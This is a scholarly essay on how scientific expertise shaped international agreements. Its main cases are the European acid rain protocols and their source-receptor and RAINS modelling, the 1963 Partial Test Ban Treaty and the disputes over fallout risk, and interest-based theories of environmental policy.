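Dimitrov's book draws on four cases: the treaties on ozone and on air pollution across borders, and the missing treaties on forests and reefs. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of one factor from the effects of others that vary with it, and Dimitrov does not claim strict causation. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and people could refrigerate food and spray deodorant without them. Millions of farmers, ranchers and loggers clear forests, often because they have no other way to make a living. Forests also stand on national territory, whereas no state owns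 the stratosphere. Any of these differences might have led to a treaty on ozone and none on forests, even if scientists had known as much about the harm from forest loss as they did about the harm from ultraviolet light.

*The role of expertise in governance processes*, by contrast, treats ozone, climate change and forestry as one kind of problem, in which states have to cooperate despite uncertainty and national interests weigh as much as claims about a common good. On this view, the ozone negotiators faced much the same difficulty as the forest negotiators and overcame it. Dimitrov would reply that the uncertainty was about different things. That is persuasive as an account of the state of knowledge, but governments also have some influence over which uncertainties count. Forest-rich states had good reason to describe deforestation as a domestic matter, and doubts about its effects abroad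 were convenient for them.

Since 1990, the evidence that forest loss causes shared harm has become much stronger, and scientists now count deforestation among the main sources of carbon dioxide after fossil fuels. Governments have responded with more voluntary promises rather than a treaty, which suggests that agreement on cross-border consequences is not enough to produce one. At the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, more than 140 leaders pledged to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. At the 2025 summit in Belém, Brazil launched a fund to pay countries that keep their tropical forests standing, but the summit's final decision contained no plan to end deforestation. According to the FAO, the world still lost about 10.9 million hectares a year to deforestation between 2015 and 2025, down from 17.6 million in the 1990s.

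Greenhouse gas emissions are the one effect of forest loss that clearly crosses borders, and governments wrote rules on them into the climate treaties. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges its parties to report the greenhouse gases that their forests absorb and release, but it only urges them to conserve the forests.

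## Shared measurements and models: acid rain in Europe

In the late 1960s, European governments had no reliable figures for the harm that acid rain from one country did to another, just as governments negotiating over forests never had them for felling. Sweden and Norway blamed their neighbours for dying fish, and the neighbours replied that sulphur dioxide was a local problem. Over the following decades, scientists from both groups of countries measured how much sulphur crossed each border and estimated how much the lakes and soils could absorb without damage. Governments then used these figures to bargain over how much each should cut its emissions.

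### From accusation to measurement

In October 1967, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén accused the nations of Europe, in a newspaper article, of "insidious chemical warfare" against one another. Rain and lakes had become markedly more acidic within a decade, and he blamed sulphur dioxide emissions from across Europe. His data were unusually good because Swedish researchers had collected rainwater since 1947 to find out how much it fertilised crops, and from 1954 their network extended to other European countries.

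Parts of this were already known. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, note that an English chemist used the term "acid rain" in 1872, and that a Norwegian professor suspected in 1927 that acid water was killing fish. The ecologist Eville Gorham worked out much of the chemistry of acid rain and its effects between 1955 and 1963, but met what he called a "thundering silence". Odén's charge that the acid came from abroad gave his government a grievance to pursue.

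Sweden took the matter to the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries, within weeks. Members of its air pollution committee thought that taller chimneys would solve the problem. According to IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018), a record of a symposium of people who took part, the Swedish delegate persuaded them by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had already travelled between continents, so sulphur could presumably cross the North Sea.

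For the 1972 Stockholm conference, a Swedish team made the first estimate of how much of the country's sulphur came from abroad. It also forecast that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emissions kept rising as they had. The OECD project that began the same year carried more weight than a Swedish study of damage to Sweden, because 11 West European countries took part, including Britain and West Germany, which Scandinavians regarded as major sources of their sulphur. The participants listed their emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and modelled its movement with weather data. They concluded in their 1977 report that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country, though they still had doubts about the amounts.

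Experts took longer to agree on the harm. When a Norwegian research programme reported in 1975 and 1976 that acid rain was affecting fish and forests, professors at the University of Oslo and representatives of foreign governments attacked the results. The programme's leading critic, the geologist Ivan Rosenqvist, thought changes in land use could explain the acid lakes. Norway appointed a new chair for the programme and ran more field experiments. In 1980 the programme concluded that sulphur from abroad had acidified lakes and rivers, though it could not show that forests were growing more slowly.

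### The 1979 convention and the "blame matrix"

By then governments had signed a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted a subject on which East and West could cooperate, and Norway pressed for air pollution. In November 1979, the United States, Canada and European states from both blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Britain and West Germany opposed binding cuts, so the parties promised only to try to limit their pollution. Cold War diplomacy therefore explains the date of the treaty at least as well as the science does.

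The convention took over the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), a monitoring network that had started in 1977. Stations in many countries measure pollutants in air and rain, governments report their emissions, and modelling centres calculate where the pollution goes. A 1984 protocol obliged its members to share the cost, so the regime paid for much of the science that its members later used.

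The main product is a table of coefficients, the *source-receptor matrix*. It rests on a simple equation for the yearly deposition at a place *j*:

d(j) = Σ a(ij) × E(i) + b(j)

Here E(i) is country *i*'s annual emissions, and a(ij) is the share of those emissions deposited at place *j*. The sum runs over all countries. The background, b(j), is deposition from sources such as volcanoes or those that cannot be assigned to a country. To find a(ij), modellers calculate how much deposition at *j* comes from country *i* and divide it by that country's total emissions. The Norwegian weather service, MET Norway, does this work for EMEP and runs its model about 250 times a year, for five pollutants and some 50 countries or regions (MET Norway 2019).

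Participants call the result the "blame matrix". A government can use it to look up who pollutes its territory and where its own emissions land. *European emission trends updated*, by the Swedish environmental group AirClim, notes that most European countries receive more than half of their sulphur and nitrogen deposition from outside their borders.

The equation assumes that a country that halves its emissions also halves its contribution everywhere. Schopp, Amann and colleagues (1999), in *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies*, report that this assumption works well enough for sulphur and nitrogen over long periods and distances, but not for ground-level ozone, which forms through reactions between several pollutants. Even for sulphur, the coefficients change over time. For example, as sulphur dioxide fell faster than ammonia, soils and plants absorbed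 sulphur dioxide from the air more quickly.

### Forest death and the flat 30 per cent cut

West Germany dropped its opposition to international sulphur cuts before anybody used the matrix to set targets. Around 1980, the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned, from long-term measurements in the Solling hills, that sulphur was releasing aluminium in the soil and threatening Europe's forests. The press took up *Waldsterben*, or forest death, and printed photographs of bare trees, many of them taken in the heavily polluted border region between Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1982, the West German government announced its support for international cuts, and the next year it required large power stations to remove most of their sulphur. The Greens entered parliament in 1983, so ministers had electoral as well as scientific reasons to act.

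By then, a group of countries that wanted action had formed a club whose members promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 made the promise binding, requiring the cut from 1980 levels by 1993. About 20 states signed, but Britain, the United States and Poland did not. Britain argued that it had already cut its emissions in the 1970s and that the benefits of further cuts were uncertain, while Poland depended on coal and had little money for filters. The protocol also let a party cut the sulphur that crossed its borders instead of its total emissions, which suited the Soviet Union because the wind carried little sulphur from its eastern regions to Europe. The 30 per cent target was a round figure that enough governments would accept, and nobody had calculated that it was what the lakes needed.

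The science of forest damage later looked weaker than it had in 1982. West German surveys reported damage to 8 per cent of the forest area in 1982 and about 50 per cent in 1984, but the foresters had changed their method in between. They judged trees mainly by thin or yellowing crowns, which drought, frost and insects also cause. In 1992, Pekka Kauppi, a Finnish forest scientist who had helped build the acid rain model described below, and two colleagues reported that Europe's stock of timber had grown by roughly a quarter since 1971. Grennfelt and colleagues, most of them veterans of acid rain research, call the alarms "often exaggerated" and say it became difficult to establish acid rain as the only cause. But trees in the most polluted areas did die, and later work confirmed that acid deposition changes soils.

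West Germany therefore acted on a consensus that was partly mistaken. Ulrich's mechanism was sound, but the forecast that forests would soon die across the country was not. The better-supported finding, that foreign sulphur was killing Scandinavian fish, had not led the government to act, presumably because the damage was in other countries.

Britain changed its policy more slowly. Its state electricity and coal companies paid for a study of acid lakes, which the British, Norwegian and Swedish science academies ran jointly from the mid-1980s. In 1986, before the study's final report, the government agreed to fit sulphur filters to three large power stations. Joint research may have helped persuade it, as it did Algeria in the Mediterranean, but the announcement also coincided with Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's visit to Norway.

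### Critical loads and the RAINS model

Under a flat percentage cut, a tonne of sulphur that falls on limestone counts the same as a tonne that falls on granite, even though soils formed from limestone neutralise acid and granite soils do not. Scientists expressed this difference as a *critical load*, the most acid that an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. In 1988, the convention's governing body decided to base the next negotiations on critical loads and asked every party to map its own. A Dutch institute wrote the manuals and combined the maps.

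The maps supplied one half of a calculation and the blame matrix the other half. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from East and West, had been building a model to combine them since 1983. It was called RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation. In its simpler mode, a user enters a set of emission cuts and the model returns the costs and the areas still at risk. In its other mode, the user enters deposition targets, and the model searches for the cheapest cuts that meet them:

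minimise Σ c(i) over all countries, subject to Σ a(ij) × (E(i) − x(i)) + b(j) ≤ D(j) at every place *j*

Here x(i) is the amount that country *i* cuts, c(i) is what the cut costs, and D(j) is the target for place *j*. Costs rise as a country runs out of cheap measures, such as low-sulphur fuel, and has to fit filters.

Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, write that the team's mixed nationality protected the model from the suspicion that a purely Swedish or Russian team's model would have met. Governments could also check the data on their own country in meetings with the modellers. Both men led the work on RAINS and so had reason to think well of it, but these are the conditions that Haas sets for usable knowledge.

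Anthony Patt's 1999 study *Separating analysis from politics* found that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political choices as the cost-benefit analysis they replaced, though policymakers saw them as less value-laden. For instance, somebody has to decide which land to count. Hordijk and Amann estimated that 30 per cent of European ecosystems were above their critical loads in 1990, while Schopp and colleagues estimated 15 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the second estimate includes Russia, whose huge forests were mostly safe. Without Russia, that estimate rises to about a quarter.

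### A lake that two countries pollute

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur a year. A lake in B receives 0.3 of a unit for every unit A emits and 0.2 for every unit B emits, with no background deposition. Deposition is therefore 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 50 units a year. The lake can bear 35, so deposition has to fall by 15. Cutting emissions by one unit costs 1 in A and 3 in B.

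| Plan | A cuts | B cuts | Reaches the lake | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut 30 per cent | 30 | 30 | 21 + 14 = 35 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Only A cuts | 50 | 0 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Only B cuts | 0 | 75 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 0 | 225 | 225 |

All three plans protect the lake. Keeping one unit of sulphur out of the lake costs about 3.3 in A (1 ÷ 0.3) and 15 in B (3 ÷ 0.2), so the model's plan makes the whole cut in A and costs less than half as much as the uniform plan.

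A has good reason to refuse. It would pay 50 to save a lake in another country, when a uniform cut would cost it 30 and staying out would cost it nothing. Its factories would also have an expense that their competitors in B would not, an objection that Hordijk and Amann say weighed heavily with real negotiators. A can also question the figures. If the lake could tolerate 40 instead of 35, A would need to cut about 33 units, a third less. A flat percentage cut needs no such figures and looks fair.

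B could pay A to agree. Any sum above 50 would leave A better off than with no treaty, and B would gain as long as the lake was worth more to it than the payment. The convention had no fund for this, but in the 1990s several Western governments forgave part of Poland's debt on condition that it spend the money on the environment, including cuts in pollution that crossed its borders. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, a 1994 article by Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, also uses damage and cost to sort states into supporters and opponents of treaties.

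### The protocols of 1994 and 1999

Before the next sulphur protocol, negotiators were planning a uniform cut of 60 per cent. RAINS showed that targeted cuts would protect more land and save several billion euros a year. But no set of cuts could bring every part of Europe below its critical load by 2000, so negotiators adopted a principle called *gap closure*. Deposition in each area would fall by the same proportion of the gap between its 1990 level and its critical load, and negotiators set that proportion at 60 per cent. In the example above, the lake's target would be 41 instead of 35. A would have to cut 30 units, as under the uniform plan, and B would not have to cut any.

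In 1992, negotiators asked IIASA to compare several scenarios. One of them would have left 7 per cent of ecosystems above their critical loads, and Hordijk and Amann write that it became the basis of the Oslo Protocol of 1994 "with minor alterations". For some countries the alterations were large. Under the scenario, Britain would have cut its emissions by nearly 80 per cent by 2000. It agreed instead to cuts of 50 per cent by 2000, 70 per cent by 2005 and 80 per cent by 2010. The protocol kept critical loads as a long-term aim that governments would pursue as far as they could without excessive cost.

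The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 applied the method to four pollutants at once: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which are vapours from fuels and solvents. Together they cause acid rain, excess nitrogen in soils and water, and ground-level ozone. Ceilings for each pollutant and country made trade-offs possible, since a country could protect the same forest by cutting either nitrogen or sulphur. Governments again used RAINS as a starting point, and many then offered ceilings looser than those in the guiding scenario.

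| Protocol | What each party had to do | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Cut sulphur by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993 | Britain, the United States, Poland |
| Oslo, 1994 | Meet its own sulphur ceilings for 2000 and, for many parties, 2005 and 2010 | The United States; Russia and Poland signed but did not ratify |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | Meet its own ceilings for four pollutants by 2010 | Russia |

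Britain had refused the flat rule but joined both later protocols, even though they required much more of it. The new method may have helped. Britain had also begun to replace coal with North Sea gas, which made large emission cuts cheap.

### How far emissions fell

European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 per cent or more since their peak around 1980 to 1990, according to Grennfelt and colleagues. Vestreng (2007) found that most European countries cut theirs by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2004, and that by 2004 Europe as a whole had apparently met the Gothenburg total for 2010, though half of the parties still had to cut further to meet their own ceilings. Governments compile these figures themselves, largely from fuel use, but EMEP's stations have independently recorded large falls in sulphur in air and rain. Ammonia emissions, which come mostly from farms, have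 fallen much less.

It is less clear whether the protocols caused the fall. Eastern European emissions dropped substantially only after the communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 to compare those that had ratified the 1985 and 1994 protocols with those that had not. After allowing for each country's existing trend, they found no significant effect of either protocol. Finus and Tjøtta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, estimated how far each country would have cut emissions in its own interest without a treaty, and concluded that the Oslo targets did not go far beyond that.

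These findings count against the idea that the protocols drove the cuts, but the shared science may still have mattered. Countries that rejected a protocol still belonged to the convention and received the same EMEP results, so comparing them with countries that joined cannot detect an effect on both. The countries that stayed out also had other obligations. Britain had not joined the 1985 protocol, but a 1988 European Community directive required it to cut sulphur from its existing large power stations by 60 per cent by 2003.

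### The revision of the Gothenburg Protocol

By 2012 human health had overtaken lakes and forests as the main concern, and governments amended the Gothenburg Protocol that year to include fine particles. In December 2023 they decided to revise it again. IIASA still does the modelling, now with GAINS, a successor to RAINS that also covers greenhouse gases.

In December 2025 the parties agreed on a framework for the calculations. It aims to halve the damage to health and ecosystems from its 2015 level by 2040. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that the main calculation assumes the population stays the same, although an ageing population suffers more from dirty air. AirClim expects this assumption to produce modest targets for the European Union. According to the article, the parties have also not settled whether "halving" refers to the most sensitive ecosystems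 or to those of medium sensitivity. The first reading would require much deeper cuts in ammonia.

At the same session, the parties paused preparations for negotiating national targets so that governments could check the model's forecasts of their own emissions. *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* (Spranger, 2026), written by the chair of the negotiating group, lists the targets among the subjects for a meeting of heads of delegation on 5 to 7 October 2026, with the talks to continue in December. The parties have asked for so many model runs that the EU warned in May 2026 of "scenario fatigue".

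They also disagree about the technical annexes, which set emission limits for particular kinds of plant, vehicle or farm. In a statement reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026), the EU argues that national targets without such limits could be "toothless". But it wants simpler annexes, because the current ones deter countries from ratifying the protocol. Britain wants the annex on farming to be voluntary guidance. The EU has accepted a proposal to finish the negotiations in 2028, three decades after the parties first used the model to negotiate over the same four pollutants.

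## Partial agreement and public alarm: nuclear fallout and the 1963 test ban

Scientists traced the worldwide spread of radioactive debris from nuclear tests before anybody traced sulphur across Europe. By the late 1950s they agreed that this debris, known as fallout, was getting into milk and children's bones, but they disagreed about whether such small amounts would kill thousands of people or none. The dispute was still unresolved in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

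### From the Bravo test to the UN radiation committee

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its force equalled 15 million tonnes of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

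Nobody doubted that people close to a test could receive a dangerous dose, but the risk to everyone else was harder to judge. A hydrogen bomb throws much of its debris into the stratosphere, from which it drifts down for years over countries that have never tested a weapon. The debris contains strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years and behaves chemically like calcium. Cows eat it with grass, children drink it in milk, and their growing bones store it close to the marrow, where radiation may cause leukaemia.

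In December 1955 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The United States had supported the committee partly to deflect calls for a test ban. Its 15 member states included both superpowers, India and Japan, so neither side could easily dismiss its figures as propaganda. In its first report, in 1958, the committee confirmed that fallout had spread worldwide but did not settle how much harm it would do. The Soviet Union wanted the report to recommend an immediate end to tests, but the majority refused. In its second report, in 1962, the committee said that a final end to tests would benefit present and future generations.

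American scientists were in much the same position. In September 1957 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists saw little disagreement about how much radiation people were receiving, though the margins of error were wide. It thought scientists could legitimately draw conflicting conclusions about the hazard from the same facts. It advised governments to give fallout moderate weight and decide about tests mainly on other grounds.

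### Why the same measurements gave different death tolls

Studies of Hiroshima survivors had shown that high doses of radiation cause leukaemia. Doses from worldwide fallout were hundreds of times lower, and any extra cases would be too few to notice among the many that occurred anyway. Scientists therefore had to make assumptions about the risk at low doses. Under the *linear no-threshold* model, half the dose carries half the risk, however small the dose, so a tiny risk spread over billions of people still causes some deaths. Under a *threshold* model, the body repairs or tolerates the damage up to a certain dose, below which radiation causes no illness.

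UN staff and experts from the committee worked through both models in the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper that UNSCEAR released without having had time to accept it. They counted every case that one year of tests would eventually cause, including cases decades later as the debris came down. If there is no threshold, the numbers of leukaemia cases worldwide are these:

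| Source of radiation | If everyone took their calcium from milk | If everyone took it from rice |
|---|---|---|
| One year of tests, at a rate that would keep fallout at its 1958 level | 365 | 2,190 |
| One year of tests, at the average rate of 1954 to 1958 | 820 | 4,920 |
| One year of natural radiation | 6,800 | 6,800 |

The calculation multiplies the number of people by the average dose and by the risk per unit of dose. Scientists at the time measured doses in *rem*, and natural sources give a person about 0.1 rem a year. A year of tests at the higher rate would eventually give each milk drinker about 0.012 rem. The figure for natural radiation implies a risk of about 23 cases per million people per rem. For 3 billion people, the result is close to the 820 in the table.

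If leukaemia occurs only above a threshold dose, the total can drop to zero. Even if tests continued indefinitely at the higher rate, the average milk drinker's marrow would receive about 1.1 rem from strontium-90 over a 70-year lifetime. Strontium settles unevenly in bone, so some of the marrow might receive ten times as much, or 11 rem, on top of about 7 rem from natural sources. With a threshold of 50 rem, for example, this person would be safe, but the average rice eater, whose worst-affected marrow would receive about 68 rem from fallout, would not.

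Diet mattered as well as the dose model, because rice carries far more strontium-90 per gram of calcium than milk does. Scientists also disagreed about which harms to include. The UN paper estimated that a year of tests would cause between 1,140 and 45,600 major genetic defects, but it did not count carbon-14, which the explosions produce and which delivers its dose over thousands of years. Pauling, the most prominent American critic of the tests, and the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov both counted it, which raised their totals.

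People who accepted the same total could still describe it very differently. A toll of 820 leukaemia cases among 3 billion people is a risk of about one in 3.7 million per person. The physicist Edward Teller, who favoured testing, compared the danger from fallout with that of being an ounce overweight, while his opponents cited the total number of deaths.

### Pauling's petition and the baby teeth

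Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, began collecting scientists' signatures against nuclear tests in 1957. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition with more than 9,000 names from over 40 countries. In it he stated the no-threshold model, that every added amount of radiation damages health, as a fact. Most of the signatories did not work on radiation, so their number is evidence of how many scientists wanted the tests to stop but little evidence of what specialists thought about low doses. The specialists did not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they shared neither a causal belief about low doses nor a policy aim.

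The St Louis baby tooth survey dealt with the part of the problem on which scientists could agree. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens, started it in late 1958, after the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested an international census of milk teeth. The crown of a tooth takes up strontium-90 while it forms and then keeps it, so a shed tooth is a record of the strontium-90 that the child, and the mother during pregnancy, took in years earlier. The organisers' booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, called the teeth that children were then losing an "irreplaceable source of scientific information".

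Schools, churches and scout groups gathered the teeth, almost 15,000 in the first year, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University. Dentists at the university ground up the crowns and measured the strontium-90 in pooled samples. The US Public Health Service paid for their laboratory, which began work only in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The laboratory used steel from a First World War battleship to shield its counter from stray radiation. By 1970 volunteers had collected about 320,000 teeth, but the laboratory never used about 100,000 of them.

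Around 1971, Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* reported a consistent ratio in the laboratory's results. In bottle-fed children, the strontium-90 concentration in an incisor was 0.63 times that in the milk sold when the tooth formed. Incisors averaged 0.45 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium for children born in 1952 to 1954, 2.19 for births in 1956, 3.46 for 1958 and 10.6 for late 1963 and early 1964, when contamination of the milk peaked.

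Teeth from California contained about half as much strontium-90 as those from St Louis, and two samples from Japan resembled the Californian ones. German teeth from the early 1950s matched St Louis teeth from the same years. Rosenthal called these data sparse but took them as a sign that fallout had reached children worldwide. He did not know how such amounts would affect the children, and the survey never tracked their health, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

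The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the treaty, but the dates make this doubtful. Children lose their first incisors at about six or seven, so the teeth that the dentists had analysed by the summer of 1963 came from children born no later than about 1957. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a fiftyfold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, but nobody could have measured it until years after the treaty. Government monitoring of milk gave more up-to-date warning.

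The survey more plausibly helped the treaty through the Senate, where the physician Eric Reiss presented its results in 1963. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) also consider it important to ratification. Their view deserves some caution, since Mangano's research group now owns and studies the unused teeth.

American diplomats had already expected that findings about exposure would influence the public whatever the death toll. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, the mission to the UN predicted that the first UNSCEAR report would strengthen opposition to tests, although it showed that the hazard from them was only a fraction of that from natural and medical radiation. The mission thought that people would oppose any danger from tests, "no matter how small". Kennedy made a similar argument on television on 26 July 1963. He acknowledged that the number of children with cancer or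 leukaemia might seem small beside natural hazards, but called it "not a statistical issue". This let him argue for the treaty without choosing between the dose models.

### The Geneva experts and underground tests

A government that stopped testing nuclear weapons wanted to know that its rivals had stopped too. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to determine whether instruments could detect secret tests. Aircraft can collect debris from an explosion in the air, and sound from an underwater explosion travels across oceans. The experts proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They concluded that it would probably detect explosions in the air or under water equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it could distinguish most earthquakes from underground explosions of 5,000 tonnes or more. The United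 States and Britain then offered to negotiate a ban on all tests, and all three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn.

The agreement on underground tests rested largely on a single American explosion in Nevada in 1957. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists can tell them apart by the first movement their instruments record, but only if the signal stands out from the background noise. New Nevada tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than the Geneva experts had assumed, so an explosion of a given size resembled a smaller earthquake than they had thought. Because small earthquakes are far more common, the monitoring network would leave many more tremors unidentified.

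The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Latter had written a book with Teller and was hardly neutral, but a 1966 test confirmed that cavities muffle explosions, though less than he had calculated. Soviet scientists disputed both findings, and joint talks in late 1959 ended without agreement. The Americans now wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Their demand fell from about 20 visits a year to seven by early 1963, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected the inspectors of spying and would accept only three.

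The negotiators solved this problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty does not provide for inspectors or joint stations, because each side could watch the air and the sea with its own instruments. Experts from both blocs had recommended in 1959 that satellites be used to monitor space, and the United States launched its first ones a week after the treaty took effect in October 1963. The treaty also prohibits any underground explosion that spreads debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts it.

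### Why the treaty came in 1963

Expert agreement on how to detect atmospheric tests cannot explain why the ban came in 1963. Experts already agreed on this in April 1959, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests and Khrushchev refused. Khrushchev refused a similar offer in 1962 and accepted one only in July 1963.

Fear of fallout alone cannot explain why the ban came in 1963 either. American protest groups had campaigned since 1957, but the Soviet Union broke the pause in testing in September 1961. That October it exploded the largest bomb ever tested, although the UN General Assembly had appealed to it not to. Soviet citizens could not campaign openly. Sakharov had published an estimate of several thousand deaths per megaton, assuming that no dose is safe. He wrote in his memoirs that in 1962 he urged the minister in charge of nuclear weapons to revive the idea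 of a partial ban. This is some evidence that the science reached the Soviet leadership, though it comes from Sakharov himself.

The shift from refusal to acceptance was mainly political. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and both leaders wanted a visible agreement afterwards. Even so, talks on a complete ban stalled again that winter over the number of inspections. Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet leadership was quarrelling openly with China, which was about to build its own bomb.

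A partial ban also restricted the superpowers only slightly, since they could continue to develop weapons underground. American military leaders supported ratification on condition that underground testing continued. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and as Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge, the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up. France and China, which had less experience of underground testing, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. In St Louis, strontium-90 in milk fell by more than half between early 1964 and 1967 and then levelled off, which Rosenthal took as a sign that new fallout was still arriving.

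Several explanations fit the treaty's exemption of underground tests, which were hard to identify, released little fallout and were the tests the weapons laboratories most wanted to keep. Later experience suggests that detection was only part of the obstacle to a complete ban. Seismologists became much better at identifying explosions, yet governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force. The 1963 case therefore suggests only that governments that wanted an agreement for other reasons could conclude a narrow treaty without expert agreement on how many people fallout would kill. They could do so because experts agreed on exposure and, for the tests the treaty banned, on detection.

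### American arms controllers and Soviet thinking

The scientists who judged whether a ban was feasible belonged to a wider group. Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, and two of its first members, James Fisk and Robert Bacher, went to Geneva for the 1958 talks. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) treats such advisers, together with strategists from universities and research institutes, as an epistemic community for arms control. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on theories about how one might start. The group's central idea was that two hostile states could both gain from limits that made a surprise attack less attractive.

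The members disagreed about why states come into conflict. According to Adler, some blamed clashing national interests, while others thought that weapons themselves caused tension. They worked together because both groups wanted arms control in the short term. This agreement is looser than Haas's definition seems to require, and it resembles the support for the test ban, which people backed for different reasons.

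Adler argues that the American government adopted the group's ideas as its negotiating position and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. In his account, this led to the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The arms controllers considered such defences dangerous because a state that felt protected might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. At a 1967 summit the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected limits on defences that he regarded as saving lives, but his government accepted such limits five years later.

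That reversal fits Adler's account, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to change its position. The United States had begun to build its own defences, which a treaty would limit, and both countries faced a costly arms race. Adler presented an early version of his study in 1988, when Western scholars could not consult the Soviet archives, so he could trace the ideas more easily in Washington than in Moscow. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who later used Soviet sources, also concluded that meetings between American and Soviet scientists had influenced Soviet policy on missile defence.

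## Power and interests as rival explanations

The Soviet Union may have accepted limits on missile defences because American scientists had persuaded its leaders, or because it could not afford an arms race. Interests may also explain the positions states took on the environmental treaties. Norway and Sweden wanted their neighbours to cut sulphur because their own fish were dying, while Britain and Poland resisted because they burned coal. The superpowers gave up only the nuclear tests they could move underground. A sceptic could have predicted most of these positions from each state's interests, without knowing what experts thought.

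Sceptics argue that experts justify decisions that governments make for other reasons. Ministers choose their advisers, pay for research and cite the findings that suit them. If so, expert agreement accompanies treaties because governments that want a treaty pay for the science that supports it. Supporters of both the interest and the power theories of regimes can take this view.

### Vulnerability and cost

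The best-known interest-based account comes from the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, who set it out in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. They expect a government's position to depend on its country's ecological vulnerability, meaning how much damage the pollution does there, and on its abatement cost, meaning what it would have to spend to cut emissions. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, rate each country high or low on both measures:

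| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

In theory, pushers demand the strictest rules, draggers resist them, and bystanders and intermediates fall in between. Bystanders could cut emissions cheaply but have little reason to, while intermediates would benefit from cuts but find them expensive. A country can change groups if engineers find a cheaper way to cut emissions. Countries that make filters or substitute chemicals may also favour strict rules because they would sell more of these products.

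Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the scheme on the Montreal Protocol and the 1985 sulphur protocol. They report that the ozone predictions were "largely borne out", but do not say for how many countries. They also report that states accepted stricter limits as the cost of replacing CFCs fell. On ozone, the scheme classed the United States as an intermediate, although that country led the campaign for controls, and West Germany as a dragger, although it came to favour deeper cuts than most of the European Community. On sulphur, the scheme explained only the pushers, since countries in the other three groups mostly did little.

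In 1995, Rowlands applied the scheme to the climate policies of 24 countries and found that 11 had behaved as it predicted. There were three possible predictions, so random guessing would have got about eight right. Kawashima interviewed experts in five industrialised countries and found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the evidence of harm or the cost. This result is as hard to explain by expert influence as by interests.

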